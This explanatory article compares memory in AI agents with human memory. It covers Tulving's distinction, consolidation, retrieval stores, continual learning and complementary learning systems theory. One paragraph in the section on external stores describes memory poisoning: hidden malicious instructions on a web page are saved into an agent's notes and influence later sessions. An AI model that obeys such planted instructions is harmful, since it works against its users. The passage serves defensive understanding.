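# Episodic and semantic memory for AI agents: consolidation, the comparison with the brain, and the evidence

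## What are episodic memory, semantic memory and consolidation?

Episodic memory is memory of particular events, with their time, place and circumstances. Semantic memory is general knowledge that can be recalled without remembering the events in which it was learned. A woman uses episodic memory when she recalls queuing in the rain outside the Louvre on a school trip. She uses semantic memory when she answers that the Louvre is in Paris, and she probably doesn't remember when she learned it. Consolidation turns recent memories into lasting ones, and many of them become more general as this happens.

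The terms come from psychology and neuroscience, and AI researchers have borrowed them for agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line, over one or many sessions. In most agents, the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed after release. Anything an agent learns in use is therefore lost unless it is saved outside the weights, usually as text. Many researchers suspect that agents would learn more from experience if they turned that text into general knowledge, as brains appear to do with experiences.

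### Tulving's distinction

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. The year before, he had organised a conference in Pittsburgh where several speakers presented models of what they called semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg recount in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that this puzzled him, because semantic memory seemed to concern the understanding of language and had little to do with remembering events or learning lists of words, then the staple of memory research. He named this other kind of memory episodic, and defined it as the kind that receives and stores information about dated events and their relations in time and space. He described semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus" of what a person knows about words, concepts and rules, and how these are related.

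An episodic memory refers to the rememberer's own life, which a fact in semantic memory need not do. Semantic memory supports inference and generalisation but doesn't record how its contents got there. Tulving also expected people to forget episodes more easily than facts. He later stopped tying semantic memory so closely to language, and he gave up the idea that episodic memory is a more or less faithful record, since much of remembering is reconstruction.

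Tulving did not at first claim that the brain has separate systems for episodic and semantic memory. In 1972 he wrote of two systems "primarily for the convenience of communication", as quoted in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020), and allowed that the separation might exist only in the theorist's mind. By 1983 he believed in two functionally distinct systems. His best evidence was a patient, K.C., described in *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002). A motorcycle accident at the age of 30 had damaged K.C.'s brain in many places. He could still play chess, and he kept most of his school mathematics and history. He could find his parents' summer cottage on a map, knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, and knew that he had spent a lot of time there. Yet he could not recollect any event from his own life, at the cottage or anywhere else, apart from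 the last minute or two.

K.C. kept facts he already knew after losing his memory for events. But he was also bad at learning new facts after the accident, so his case doesn't show that people can acquire facts without episodic memory. Duff and colleagues conclude from a wider review of amnesic patients that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is necessary for both kinds of memory. Some psychologists reject the idea of separate systems altogether. The dispute has limited bearing on software design, because an engineer can build two stores whether or not the brain has them.

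### From three failures to one rule

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent to deploy its application. One Monday the deployment fails. After some searching, the agent finds that an automated test run has left a lock on the test database, which prevents other programs from changing it. The agent releases the lock, and the deployment goes through. On Thursday, in a new session, the deployment fails with a different error message, but the cause is again a lock on the test database, this time from a team member's script. The following week, a lock on the test database makes the deployment fail a third time.

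The logs of the three sessions are episodic memories, each with a date, an error message and a cause. The rule "Release the lock before deploying" is a semantic memory because it applies beyond the logged sessions, and an agent can follow it without knowing which sessions it came from. Consolidation is the process of deriving the rule from the logs.

The rule omits details, so an engineer who later wants to know whose script left the lock will not find out from it. The rule also goes beyond its evidence, since three failures with one cause do not guarantee that a fourth will have the same cause. Forming the rule requires a person or program to notice that the three logs are related, even though their error messages differ.

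Neuroscientists use the word consolidation in two senses. Synaptic consolidation stabilises the connections between nerve cells within hours of learning. Systems consolidation takes weeks to years, during which a memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. AI researchers usually mean something like the second. According to *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, many regions take part in a memory from the start and how much each contributes seems to change over time, so consolidation should not be pictured as a file moving from one folder to another. The memory's content also changes from detailed traces to something closer to the gist, which *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* calls semanticization. According to complementary learning systems theory, the most influential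 account of why a brain would work this way, the brain combines a fast learning system with a slow one.

Duff and colleagues list, as one proposal among several, the idea that all memories start as episodes and some lose their context and become knowledge. This idea was not part of Tulving's original distinction. He put the two in nearly the opposite order, holding that semantic memory came first in evolution and comes first in childhood, and that an event must go through semantic processing before it can be stored as an episode. The two views are compatible, and the coding agent needs both processes. It could not have logged "the database was locked" unless its model had already learned something about what a lock is.

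### The three places where an agent can hold information

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model on its own as stateless, meaning that nothing persists from one call to the next. An agent built around the model can hold information in three places.

The context window is the text that the model can read at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. The model can immediately use anything that the surrounding software adds to this text, but loses it when the session ends. It often loses it sooner, because a long session fills the window and the software then has to cut or summarise the older parts. As it reads, the model also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. *Learning to Remember* (Han,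 Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory for language models, classes such caches as internal memory, together with the weights. However, an ordinary session cache is more like the context window in how long it lasts.

An external store is anything outside the model that later sessions can read, such as a folder of notes, a log or a database. The agent or its software saves text there, either raw or as extracted facts, and the text stays until someone deletes or overwrites it. Stored text can influence what the model does next only through retrieval, which means searching the store and copying the results into the context window.

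The weights change only through training. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the output the trainers want and slightly adjusts a very large number of weights to reduce the difference. A variant that needs less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. What training adds affects every later session without any search and lasts until further training disturbs it. But nobody can look at the weights and read the rule about the lock, and removing it may require more training.

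| Place | How information gets in | How long it lasts | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Software appends text | Until the session ends or the window overflows | Add or remove text |
| External store | Agent or software saves text or records | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Edit the entry |
| Weights | Training | Until further training changes it | Retrain or edit the weights, with possible side effects |

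On Monday, everything the coding agent learned about the lock was in its context window. If the team has given it no memory store, Thursday's session starts from nothing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual way of building agents: the agent takes a task, works on it, delivers the result, and resets. Confusingly, the paper calls such agents "episodic", meaning that each task is a closed episode that leaves nothing behind. If the store contains logs, Thursday's session can look up Monday's, as long as the search connects two different error messages. If the store contains the rule itself, the agent only needs to read one line. If the rule is in the model's weights, the agent doesn't need to search at all, but few agents store what they learn this way, which is one reason people complain that their memory is static.

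The kind of memory therefore doesn't depend on where it is stored. A log or a rule can be in the context window, in an external store or, through training, in the model's weights. Han and colleagues reserve the word "memory" for systems that also determine what to keep, when to revise it, how to handle conflicting entries and what to delete. A larger context window or a better search engine alone does not meet that definition.

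### Continual learning, forgetting and transfer

Continual learning means learning from a stream of tasks or data, one after another, without starting again. Ordinary training instead shuffles all the examples together and goes through them repeatedly. Neural networks are bad at continual learning because they use the same weights for every task, and training on a new task changes those weights to suit that task alone. The resulting sharp loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

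Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, made twenty tasks from images of handwritten digits, rotating the digits by a different fixed angle for each task. A small network trained on examples from all the tasks shuffled together, with five passes over the data, recognised 89% of the test digits. When the same network was trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, it ended at 43%. It did better with only one pass per task, ending at 53%.

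To tell forgetting apart from plain failure to learn, the two researchers test the model on every task after each stage of training. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ once the model has finished learning task $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Backward transfer is then

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

For each task except the last, the formula subtracts the model's score just after it learned that task from its score at the end of training. It then averages the differences. A negative result means that later learning damaged earlier abilities, and a positive result means that it improved them.

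Suppose the software team trains its model first on deployments and then on database migrations, which change how a database is laid out. After the first stage, 90% of test deployments succeed, so $R_{1,1} = 0.90$. After the second, only 60% do, so $R_{2,1} = 0.60$. With two tasks there is only one difference to average, so backward transfer is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. If training on migrations had taught the model something useful about locks, the deployment success rate might have risen to 95%, for a backward transfer of +0.05.

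Forward transfer measures how much learning earlier tasks helps with a task that the model has not yet trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the model's score on the new task and subtract the score of a randomly initialised network. For a pretrained model, the natural baseline is its own score before it trains on any of the tasks. If the team's model completed 40% of migrations before training and 55% after training on deployments alone, forward transfer is +0.15.

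Not all papers define these terms this way. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), forward transfer is the score on a task just after learning it, minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. If the team's model reaches 85% on migrations and a fresh copy trained only on migrations reaches 80%, the same model's forward transfer is +0.05 instead of +0.15. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the older definition of forward transfer but flips the sign of the backward measure, so the loss of 0.30 appears as +0.30 and lower is better. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

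A system that learns little can also score well on backward transfer, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each rotation its own small network, learning one task could not overwrite another and backward transfer was zero, but accuracy reached only 67% because no task could benefit from the others. An agent with frozen weights and an empty store also scores zero.

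### Soar and CoALA

Cognitive architectures, which are programs that model perception, memory and decision-making on human psychology, had separate stores for different kinds of memory decades ago, long before language models. Soar, which dates from the 1980s, has a working memory for the current situation and goals, and three long-term memories: procedural for rules of action, semantic for facts, and episodic for past experience. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that Soar automatically saves episodes as snapshots of working memory. An agent can retrieve an episode from a partial description, then step forwards or backwards to the neighbouring ones. Facts enter semantic memory only when the agent explicitly stores them. Soar therefore has both of Tulving's kinds of memory but does not automatically transfer information between them.

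Soar does have a different way to learn from problems. When it has no rule for what to do next, it opens a subproblem, works out an answer, and compiles the steps into a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur. A Soar agent with the right background knowledge might learn its rule from a single locked database. ACT-R, the other well-known architecture of this family, keeps facts and events in a single store. Laird, who helped to create Soar, considers this the least fundamental difference between the two designs.

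These programs became less popular because they needed many hand-written rules and a world that logic could describe. Language models relax both requirements, and Sumers and colleagues adapted the old scheme to them in a framework called Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), which has the same four memories. Working memory is the data from which the software assembles each prompt. Episodic memory keeps earlier experience, and semantic memory keeps knowledge about the world and the agent itself. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's own program code. In CoALA, learning means any writing to a long-term memory. One of its examples resembles the rule about the lock. Reflexion, an early language agent, examined its failed attempts at household tasks and stored conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for later tries.

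CoALA's vocabulary has spread more widely than its mechanisms. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten of the older architectures with current agent software and found that many of the resemblances arose independently. They also point out that a component labelled "memory" may be a checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of skills. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names episodic and semantic memory but has no separate rules for how each should change. On this view, a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless something consolidates it. The coding agent would keep the rule about the lock until the team changes its database, and could delete the three logs. Deleting them is risky, though, because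 they are the only way to check whether the rule was right.

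## Why is the memory of current agents called shallow or static?

In the most common design, an agent writes notes to an external store and searches them later. Critics call this memory static because the model inside the agent never changes, however many notes the agent collects. They call it shallow because the agent finds notes by their similarity to the current situation, and similar wording is often a poor guide to whether a note applies.

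### Writing a note and finding it again

Suppose the software team gives its coding agent a store of this kind. At the end of Monday's session, the agent writes a note that the deployment failed because a test run had left the test database locked, and that releasing the lock fixed it. An embedding model, a separate and usually much smaller neural network, turns the note into a list of numbers called a vector. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software saves the note and its vector together.

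On Thursday the deployment fails again, and the software turns the new error message into a vector in the same way. It then compares this vector with those in the store, typically by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the error message and $m$ is the vector of a stored note. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software copies the text of the few highest-scoring notes into the context window. The model uses these notes and the error message to choose its next step.

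Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how a search can fetch the wrong note. Say Monday's note has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Thursday's error message has (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is the sum of the products, 0.48. Thursday's message mentions a timeout, and the store also contains an old note about a slow network, with the vector (0, 0.28, 0.96). Its similarity to the message is 0.77. If the software fetches only the closest note, the agent will start by investigating the network. The lock caused both failures, but Thursday's message doesn't mention a lock, so little in its text connects it to Monday's note. A better embedding model or a search that returned more notes might have found the right one.

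Memory tools for developers build on this loop, and *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes several. LangGraph separates the saved state of one conversation from a store that all conversations share. Mem0 and LangMem extract information worth keeping across sessions, while Graphiti represents relationships that change over time. Developers must still decide what to capture, when a new entry replaces an old one, and how to delete something that the software has already summarised or indexed elsewhere.

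None of these steps changes the model's weights. If someone empties the agent's store after a year of work, the agent will handle the next deployment as it would have on its first day. Even with the store intact, the agent has to find and read the note about locks every time, and work out again what follows from it.

### The comparison with amnesia

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their older memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Such a person remembers life before the amnesia and the last few moments. A language model similarly knows what it learned in training and what is in its context window. The end of training corresponds to the onset of the amnesia.

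The comparison rests on how a transformer, the design behind most language models, works. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through alternating attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers combine information from each token with information from earlier ones. Feedforward layers process each token separately, using weights that hold much of what the model learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues describe both by their update frequency, which is how often a component changes per unit of time. They assign attention an infinite frequency, because what it holds changes with every new token, and feedforward layers a frequency of zero, because they don't change after training. When the session ends, the software discards what attention held, and none of it has reached the feedforward layers. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, a summary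 for a wider audience, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) describe attention as the model's short-term memory and the feedforward layers as its long-term memory.

"Infinite" is a figure of speech, since attention takes in one token at a time. The key-value cache changes during a session, but the attention layers' own weights are as frozen as the rest of the model's. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the comparison, therefore counts those weights as part of the distant past.

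Some newer designs train part of the model while it reads, a technique known as test-time training. The usual versions do not cure the amnesia either, because what that part learns is lost along with the text it came from. Developers could instead keep training the whole model after release. But according to the 2026 paper, repeating the original training with new data added costs too much to do often, and frequent small updates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting. So developers release a model whose knowledge stops at a certain date and becomes outdated.

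All this applies only to the model itself. An agent with an external store is more like an amnesic patient who keeps a diary and can look up earlier events in it.

### The memo argument

Some researchers argue that an agent's stored notes do not count as memory. They compare the notes to a memo and describe searching them as lookup. On this view, an agent that only looks things up can remain a novice however many notes it collects and however well it organises them.

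Their most general claim is that an agent's notes help it only while they are in its context window. Without them, the frozen model behaves as it did before the agent wrote them. This holds however well the model uses its notes, but only because it is nearly true by definition. A frozen agent that always found the right note would be hard to tell apart from one that had learned. The difference matters in practice when the search fails, or when finding and reading the notes is too slow or expensive. The proponents make an exception for systems that train the search component on the agent's successes and failures. Such an agent does change durably, although its language model stays the same.

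They make a further claim about performance, for tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways, and support it with a theorem. Suppose the software team runs 20 services and often deploys two of them together. The right settings depend on both services, according to some rule that nobody has written down. In general, $k$ concepts make

$$N = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 20 services make 190. The agent has stored the correct settings for $n$ of these pairs.

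The theorem is generous to retrieval in one respect. If a pair is in the store, the agent is assumed to find the entry and get the settings right every time. For any other pair, it has to retrieve entries about similar pairs and infer the settings from them. The crucial assumption is that its accuracy on these unseen pairs is at most $\bar{\alpha}$, a number below 1. This figure covers everything the frozen model can do with the retrieved text, including reasoning step by step. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

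$$\frac{n + (N-n)\,\bar{\alpha}}{N}$$

If the team wants an accuracy of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error it will tolerate, rearranging gives the smallest number of pairs that the agent must store:

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\,N$$

If the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent must store (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75 of the pairs. Three quarters of 190 is 142.5, so it needs at least 143. It then gets those 143 right, along with 60% of the other 47, for a total of about 171 out of 190. If the team grows from 20 services to 40, there are 780 pairs and the agent must store 585 of them, about four times as many.

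For a system that trains its weights on the same examples, the proponents take an upper bound from statistical learning theory. Suppose that the true rule belongs to a known family of rules, and that the training procedure reliably finds a member of this family that fits the examples. Then the number of randomly drawn examples that is enough to reach the target is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}$$

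Here $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing the target because of an unlucky sample, and $d$ measures how flexible the family is. For rules with yes-or-no answers, $d$ is the size of the largest set of cases for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the family. The number of concepts does not appear in the formula. If the rule stays as simple when the team adds services, training needs about the same number of examples, while the number of entries needed for retrieval grows with the square of the number of services. If every new service has its own quirk, $d$ grows too, and the advantage of training is smaller. The formula omits a constant factor, so it doesn't give a number to compare with 143.

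### When reading the notes is enough

The lower bound depends heavily on $\bar{\alpha}$. If the model gets 80% of unseen pairs right instead of 60%, the required number of stored pairs drops from 143 to 95. At 90%, the model meets the target by inference alone, and the bound falls to zero. The agent then needs only enough entries for the model to work out the rule.

The argument's proponents acknowledge this condition. Their proof that in-context accuracy must fall short also requires extra conditions, so in general the accuracy has to be measured. When the answers follow no pattern, the model can only guess on unseen pairs, but training can't help either because there is no rule to learn. The argument therefore applies only when a rule is regular enough for training to find but too hard for the model to infer from its context.

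The example meant to show that such cases exist is not very convincing. The concepts are numbers, and the rule is to multiply two of them, add a secret constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the store records that 7 and 12 give 90. Since 7 × 12 = 84, the constant is 6. For 9 and 15, the rule gives 135 + 6 = 141, which leaves a remainder of 40. One example is enough to learn this rule in training, whereas a frozen language model is supposedly too bad at such arithmetic to use it. But an agent that can run code could do the calculation in a line or two, provided it knows the form of the rule. The trained system in the theorem does know the form, because every rule in its family has it. If it didn't, one example would not be enough for training either.

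The evidence on how well models learn from text they have never seen depends on the date and the task. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 documents containing new knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks where models had to find laws in experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. Many failures occurred because the models ignored information they had been given. If accuracy on unseen pairs is that low, an agent has to store nearly all of them.

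These results date from early 2026, and models have since become far better at working out unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-2, one of ARC Prize's puzzle tests of this ability, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same change to a new grid. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. Both scores exceed a target of 90%, so with that target there is no gap for the theorem to describe on tasks like these. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must discover how a small game works by playing it, and its score depends partly on how many actions it uses. GPT-6.2 scored 100%. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, finished levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

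The software around a model also affects how well it learns in context, so a low $\bar{\alpha}$ can result from that software. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 until the company changed two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context window, and the other compacted the context as it filled up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled without any change to the weights. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

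Still, a puzzle fits easily into a context window, unlike years of a company's logs. The documents in CL-bench are closer to what an agent handles at work, so near-perfect puzzle scores don't show that reading is enough for that work.

Proponents of the memo argument suggest a more direct test. Several agents with the same underlying model would work in one domain for many sessions, encountering each concept only separately, and would then be given tasks that combine two or more concepts. One agent would retrieve its raw records, another would retrieve written rules, a third would have its weights trained on its experience, and a fourth would combine retrieval with training. All would get the same data and the same amount of computation. If an agent with frozen weights consistently performed as well as the trained ones, the performance claim would be false for that domain. The proponents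 have not run a compute-matched comparison on a frontier model, and in existing experiments the better method varies with the task.

### What external stores are good for

An external store has advantages over weights. A member of the software team can open a note, see which session it came from, and correct it. The team can also restrict the note to one project or delete it without changing anything else about the agent. A faulty weight update may be hard to detect and undo. An external store therefore suits facts that change often, such as who is on call this week, and facts about individual users. A note can also state a general rule, such as the one about the lock.

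Proponents of the memo argument accept most of this. They want agents to keep their memory stores and add training as a separate, guarded step. Before an update takes effect, developers should be able to trace the experiences behind it, restore the previous version, and block the update if old abilities get worse.

Memory stores also have a security weakness. If an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and saves them in a note, they can influence every later session that retrieves it. Suppose each contact with outside material has a probability $p$ of leaving such a note. After $t$ independent contacts, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^t$, which is about 63% when $p$ is one in a thousand and $t$ is a thousand. This assumes that nobody filters, checks or deletes anything, so it overstates the danger for a well-run system. Training on the same notes would carry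 the instructions into the weights, where they are harder to remove. Even without an attacker, outdated notes can leave an agent worse off than having no memory.

The advantages of a store therefore depend on someone correcting and deleting its contents, which researchers have studied less than filling and searching it. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics, and recorded which operations each work deals with. One work can count towards several operations.

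| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve entries | 269 | 62% |
| Write entries | 200 | 46% |
| Organise entries | 128 | 29% |
| Update entries | 127 | 29% |
| Audit how entries were used | 88 | 20% |
| Forget entries | 66 | 15% |
| Roll back decisions based on bad entries | 27 | 6% |

None of the works reports how often an agent recovered after its memory had been corrupted, or what the recovery cost. The search probably didn't cause this imbalance, because Ding and colleagues looked specifically for work on deletion, permissions and rollback, and eight search rounds with that aim contributed 171 of the 435 works. A second person, who labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, mostly agreed on the operations. Ding and colleagues stress that the counts describe this selection and not the whole field. The gap is also narrowing, as the share of works that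 deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Removing information from an agent's memory can take more than deleting one entry. Suppose the colleague whose script locked the database asks the team to remove their name. Deleting Thursday's log is not enough if the agent has since written a summary that mentions them, or copied the log into a store that other agents share. To find every mention, the software needs a record of which entries came from which. But if that record is permanent, so that nobody can tamper with it, it may still contain the name.

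### Combining notes with rare training

In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), a group of 24 researchers, argue for using both kinds of learning. The paper grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They call their proposal modular memory. A pretrained core model supplies general knowledge and skills, a working memory holds what matters to the current task, and a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences from earlier tasks.

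While the agent works, it learns only by saving what happened to long-term memory and retrieving it into working memory when it is relevant again. Occasionally, when enough experience has accumulated and no task is waiting, the system trains the core model on the useful parts of its long-term memory. This training is meant to teach the model general patterns rather than individual records, so that it needs to look things up less often. During the same pause, the system compresses its long-term memory and drops what it no longer needs.

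Dorovatas and colleagues think that neither kind of learning is enough alone. With a frozen model, the store either grows without limit or has to be compressed so heavily that important details may be lost. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and performance tends to fall as they grow. A frozen model also cannot adapt when its tasks or its users' needs change fundamentally. Training the weights after every experience causes forgetting, can make training unstable, and gradually reduces a network's ability to learn anything new. Moving the frequent training into a separate neural memory does not help, because the forgetting then happens in that memory.

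The division between fast and slow learning comes from complementary learning systems theory. The proposal includes no experiment. Dorovatas and colleagues discuss one earlier system that combined retrieval with periodic training, but its memory was confined to single conversations and kept growing, and its developers did not test it on a changing stream of experience. Deciding what the core model should learn, and when, is still an open problem.

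## How does the brain turn experiences into lasting knowledge?

According to complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, the hippocampus records an event almost at once, and the neocortex learns from that record slowly. The hippocampus reactivates the record many times, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections between neurons in the neocortex, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) asked why the brain doesn't store memories in the neocortex from the start, if they end up there anyway, and why the transfer takes so long. They looked for the answer in artificial neural networks, which can work out general knowledge from examples but damage that knowledge when they learn something new too quickly.

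### Teaching a network about penguins

The psychologist David Rumelhart designed a small network that learns facts about living things. Its input is a concept, such as "robin", and a relation, such as "can". Its output should be every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Between input and output, the concept activates a group of eight units, whose pattern of activity is the network's internal representation of that concept.

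McClelland and colleagues trained this network by going through all the facts 500 times and changing the connections a little after each fact. After 25 passes the patterns were still haphazard, and the one for "oak" was closer to "canary" than to "pine". After 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals. By the end it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Robins and canaries ended up with similar patterns because most questions about them have the same answers. The network could then generalise. After learning that a sparrow is a bird, it also output that a sparrow can fly and has feathers, without being trained on either fact.

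The researchers then used two methods, with the same learning rate, to teach the network about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. In focused learning, they repeated only the new facts. In interleaved learning, they mixed the new facts with all the old ones. They kept testing the network on the 15 questions it could already answer about what living things can do, to check whether the new learning damaged what it knew.

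Focused learning taught the network about penguins much faster, but the network also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim, but its answers about other birds became much worse. With interleaved learning, the network needed more presentations of the penguin facts, but it learned them with hardly any damage to what it already knew. Whenever training on the penguin weakened the link between birds and flying, training on the robin restored it, so the only changes that lasted were those that set the penguin apart from other birds.

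McCloskey and Cohen reported a more extreme case of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. People who learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana, can still recall more than half of the first list. A network trained in the same order lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right. Giving each item its own units would prevent this, but it would also keep the network from generalising, as with the separate networks that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried.

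### Why general knowledge takes many small steps

Interleaving protects old knowledge, but it doesn't by itself explain why each step must be small. One reason is statistical. A single experience is only one sample of how the world works, so a learner that wants the general pattern has to average over many. Simple learning rules do this by moving an estimate $w$ part of the way towards each new observation $x$:

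$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(x - w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the coding agent is estimating what share of failed deployments are caused by a locked database, and the true figure is 80%. Each failure counts as 1 if a lock caused it and 0 if not. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate reflects only the latest failure, so it jumps between 0% and 100%. With a rate of 0.1, it settles around 80%, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. A rate of 0.01 reduces the error to about 3 points, but the estimate takes longer to get close to 80%. Starting from zero, it takes about 22 failures to get nine tenths of the way there at a rate of 0.1, and about 230 at a rate of 0.01.

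The other reason applies to networks with several layers, where the best change to one connection depends on the current values of the others. If training changes all the connections by a large amount at once, the changes undermine each other and the network can overshoot.

An animal can't always wait for hundreds of samples. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, an update of the theory, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and has to remember the place after that one encounter. Making large changes to a slow-learning network to store the event could disrupt what the animal knows about less dangerous creatures. In the theory, a second system avoids this by storing single events quickly and keeping them separate.

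### How the hippocampus keeps similar events apart

The hippocampus receives a summary of activity in the neocortex through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It represents the event with a sparse code, in which only a small share of neurons is active. Kumaran and colleagues cite estimates that an event activates about 7–10% of neurons in the entorhinal cortex, about 0.5–1% in the dentate gyrus (the first stage of the hippocampus) and about 2.5% in CA3 (the next stage). Two random patterns that each use 1% of the neurons share, on average, 1% of their active neurons. Learning about one event therefore rarely changes the connections that store another.

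But real events aren't random, and similar events reach the hippocampus as similar patterns. Pattern separation makes these patterns more different. A simple way to do this is to have neurons that respond to combinations of features instead of single ones. For example, five features might describe a failed deployment: "deployment", "database", "test run", "script" and "network". Monday's failure has "deployment", "database" and "test run", and Thursday's has "deployment", "database" and "script", so they share two of their three features, or 67%.

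Now suppose there is one neuron for each possible pair of features, ten in all. Monday's failure activates three of them: deployment–database, deployment–test run and database–test run. Thursday's also activates three, but shares only deployment–database with Monday's. The overlap falls from 67% to 33%, and the code becomes sparser, with 30% of neurons active instead of 60%. With neurons for combinations of three features, the two failures would have no active neurons in common. Animals with damage to the dentate gyrus have trouble learning to respond differently in two very similar places, but not in two dissimilar ones, as we would expect if the dentate gyrus works this way.

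The hippocampus must also recover a whole event from part of it, which is called pattern completion. During the event, the connections between the active neurons in CA3 become stronger. If some of these neurons become active again later, they reactivate the rest. Seeing the watering hole then brings back the memory of the lion, and connections leading out of the hippocampus recreate the corresponding activity in the neocortex. Separation and completion have opposite effects on similar inputs. In computer models, CA3 completes the old pattern when the new input overlaps strongly with it, and starts a new one when the overlap is small.

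But separation also discards what events have in common. If the coding agent only stored its failures this way, it would not confuse them with one another, but it would not learn the rule about the lock either. In CLS theory, the brain learns such rules mainly in the neocortex, where similar things have overlapping codes.

### Evidence from amnesia

The first dramatic evidence came from the patient H.M., whom Scoville and Milner described in 1957. Surgeons had removed large parts of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain. He could remember very little that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it, yet his intelligence and his memory of earlier events seemed intact. Patients with similar damage can still learn skills gradually, such as tracing a figure that they see only in a mirror. They can also learn what a set of examples has in common,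 and then judge as well as healthy people whether a new item fits. McClelland and colleagues attribute this learning to small changes that build up in the neocortex and other brain areas without the hippocampus.

H.M.'s older memories could have survived even if the neocortex does not keep learning from the hippocampus. The brain might make two copies of every memory at the start, one in the hippocampus and one in the neocortex, with the hippocampal copy fading faster. Damage to the hippocampus would then leave only the neocortical copies, and recent memories would be at least as good as old ones. If the neocortex does keep learning from the hippocampus, older memories could be better than recent ones because the neocortex had more time to learn them before the damage.

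Kim and Fanselow tested this with rats in 1992. They placed each rat in an unfamiliar box and gave it 15 pairings of a tone with an electric shock to the feet. They damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, and returned the rat to the box a week after surgery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the box. The longer the delay, the more of the memory survived. Fear of the tone did not depend on the hippocampus, so the rats hadn't lost the ability to be afraid.

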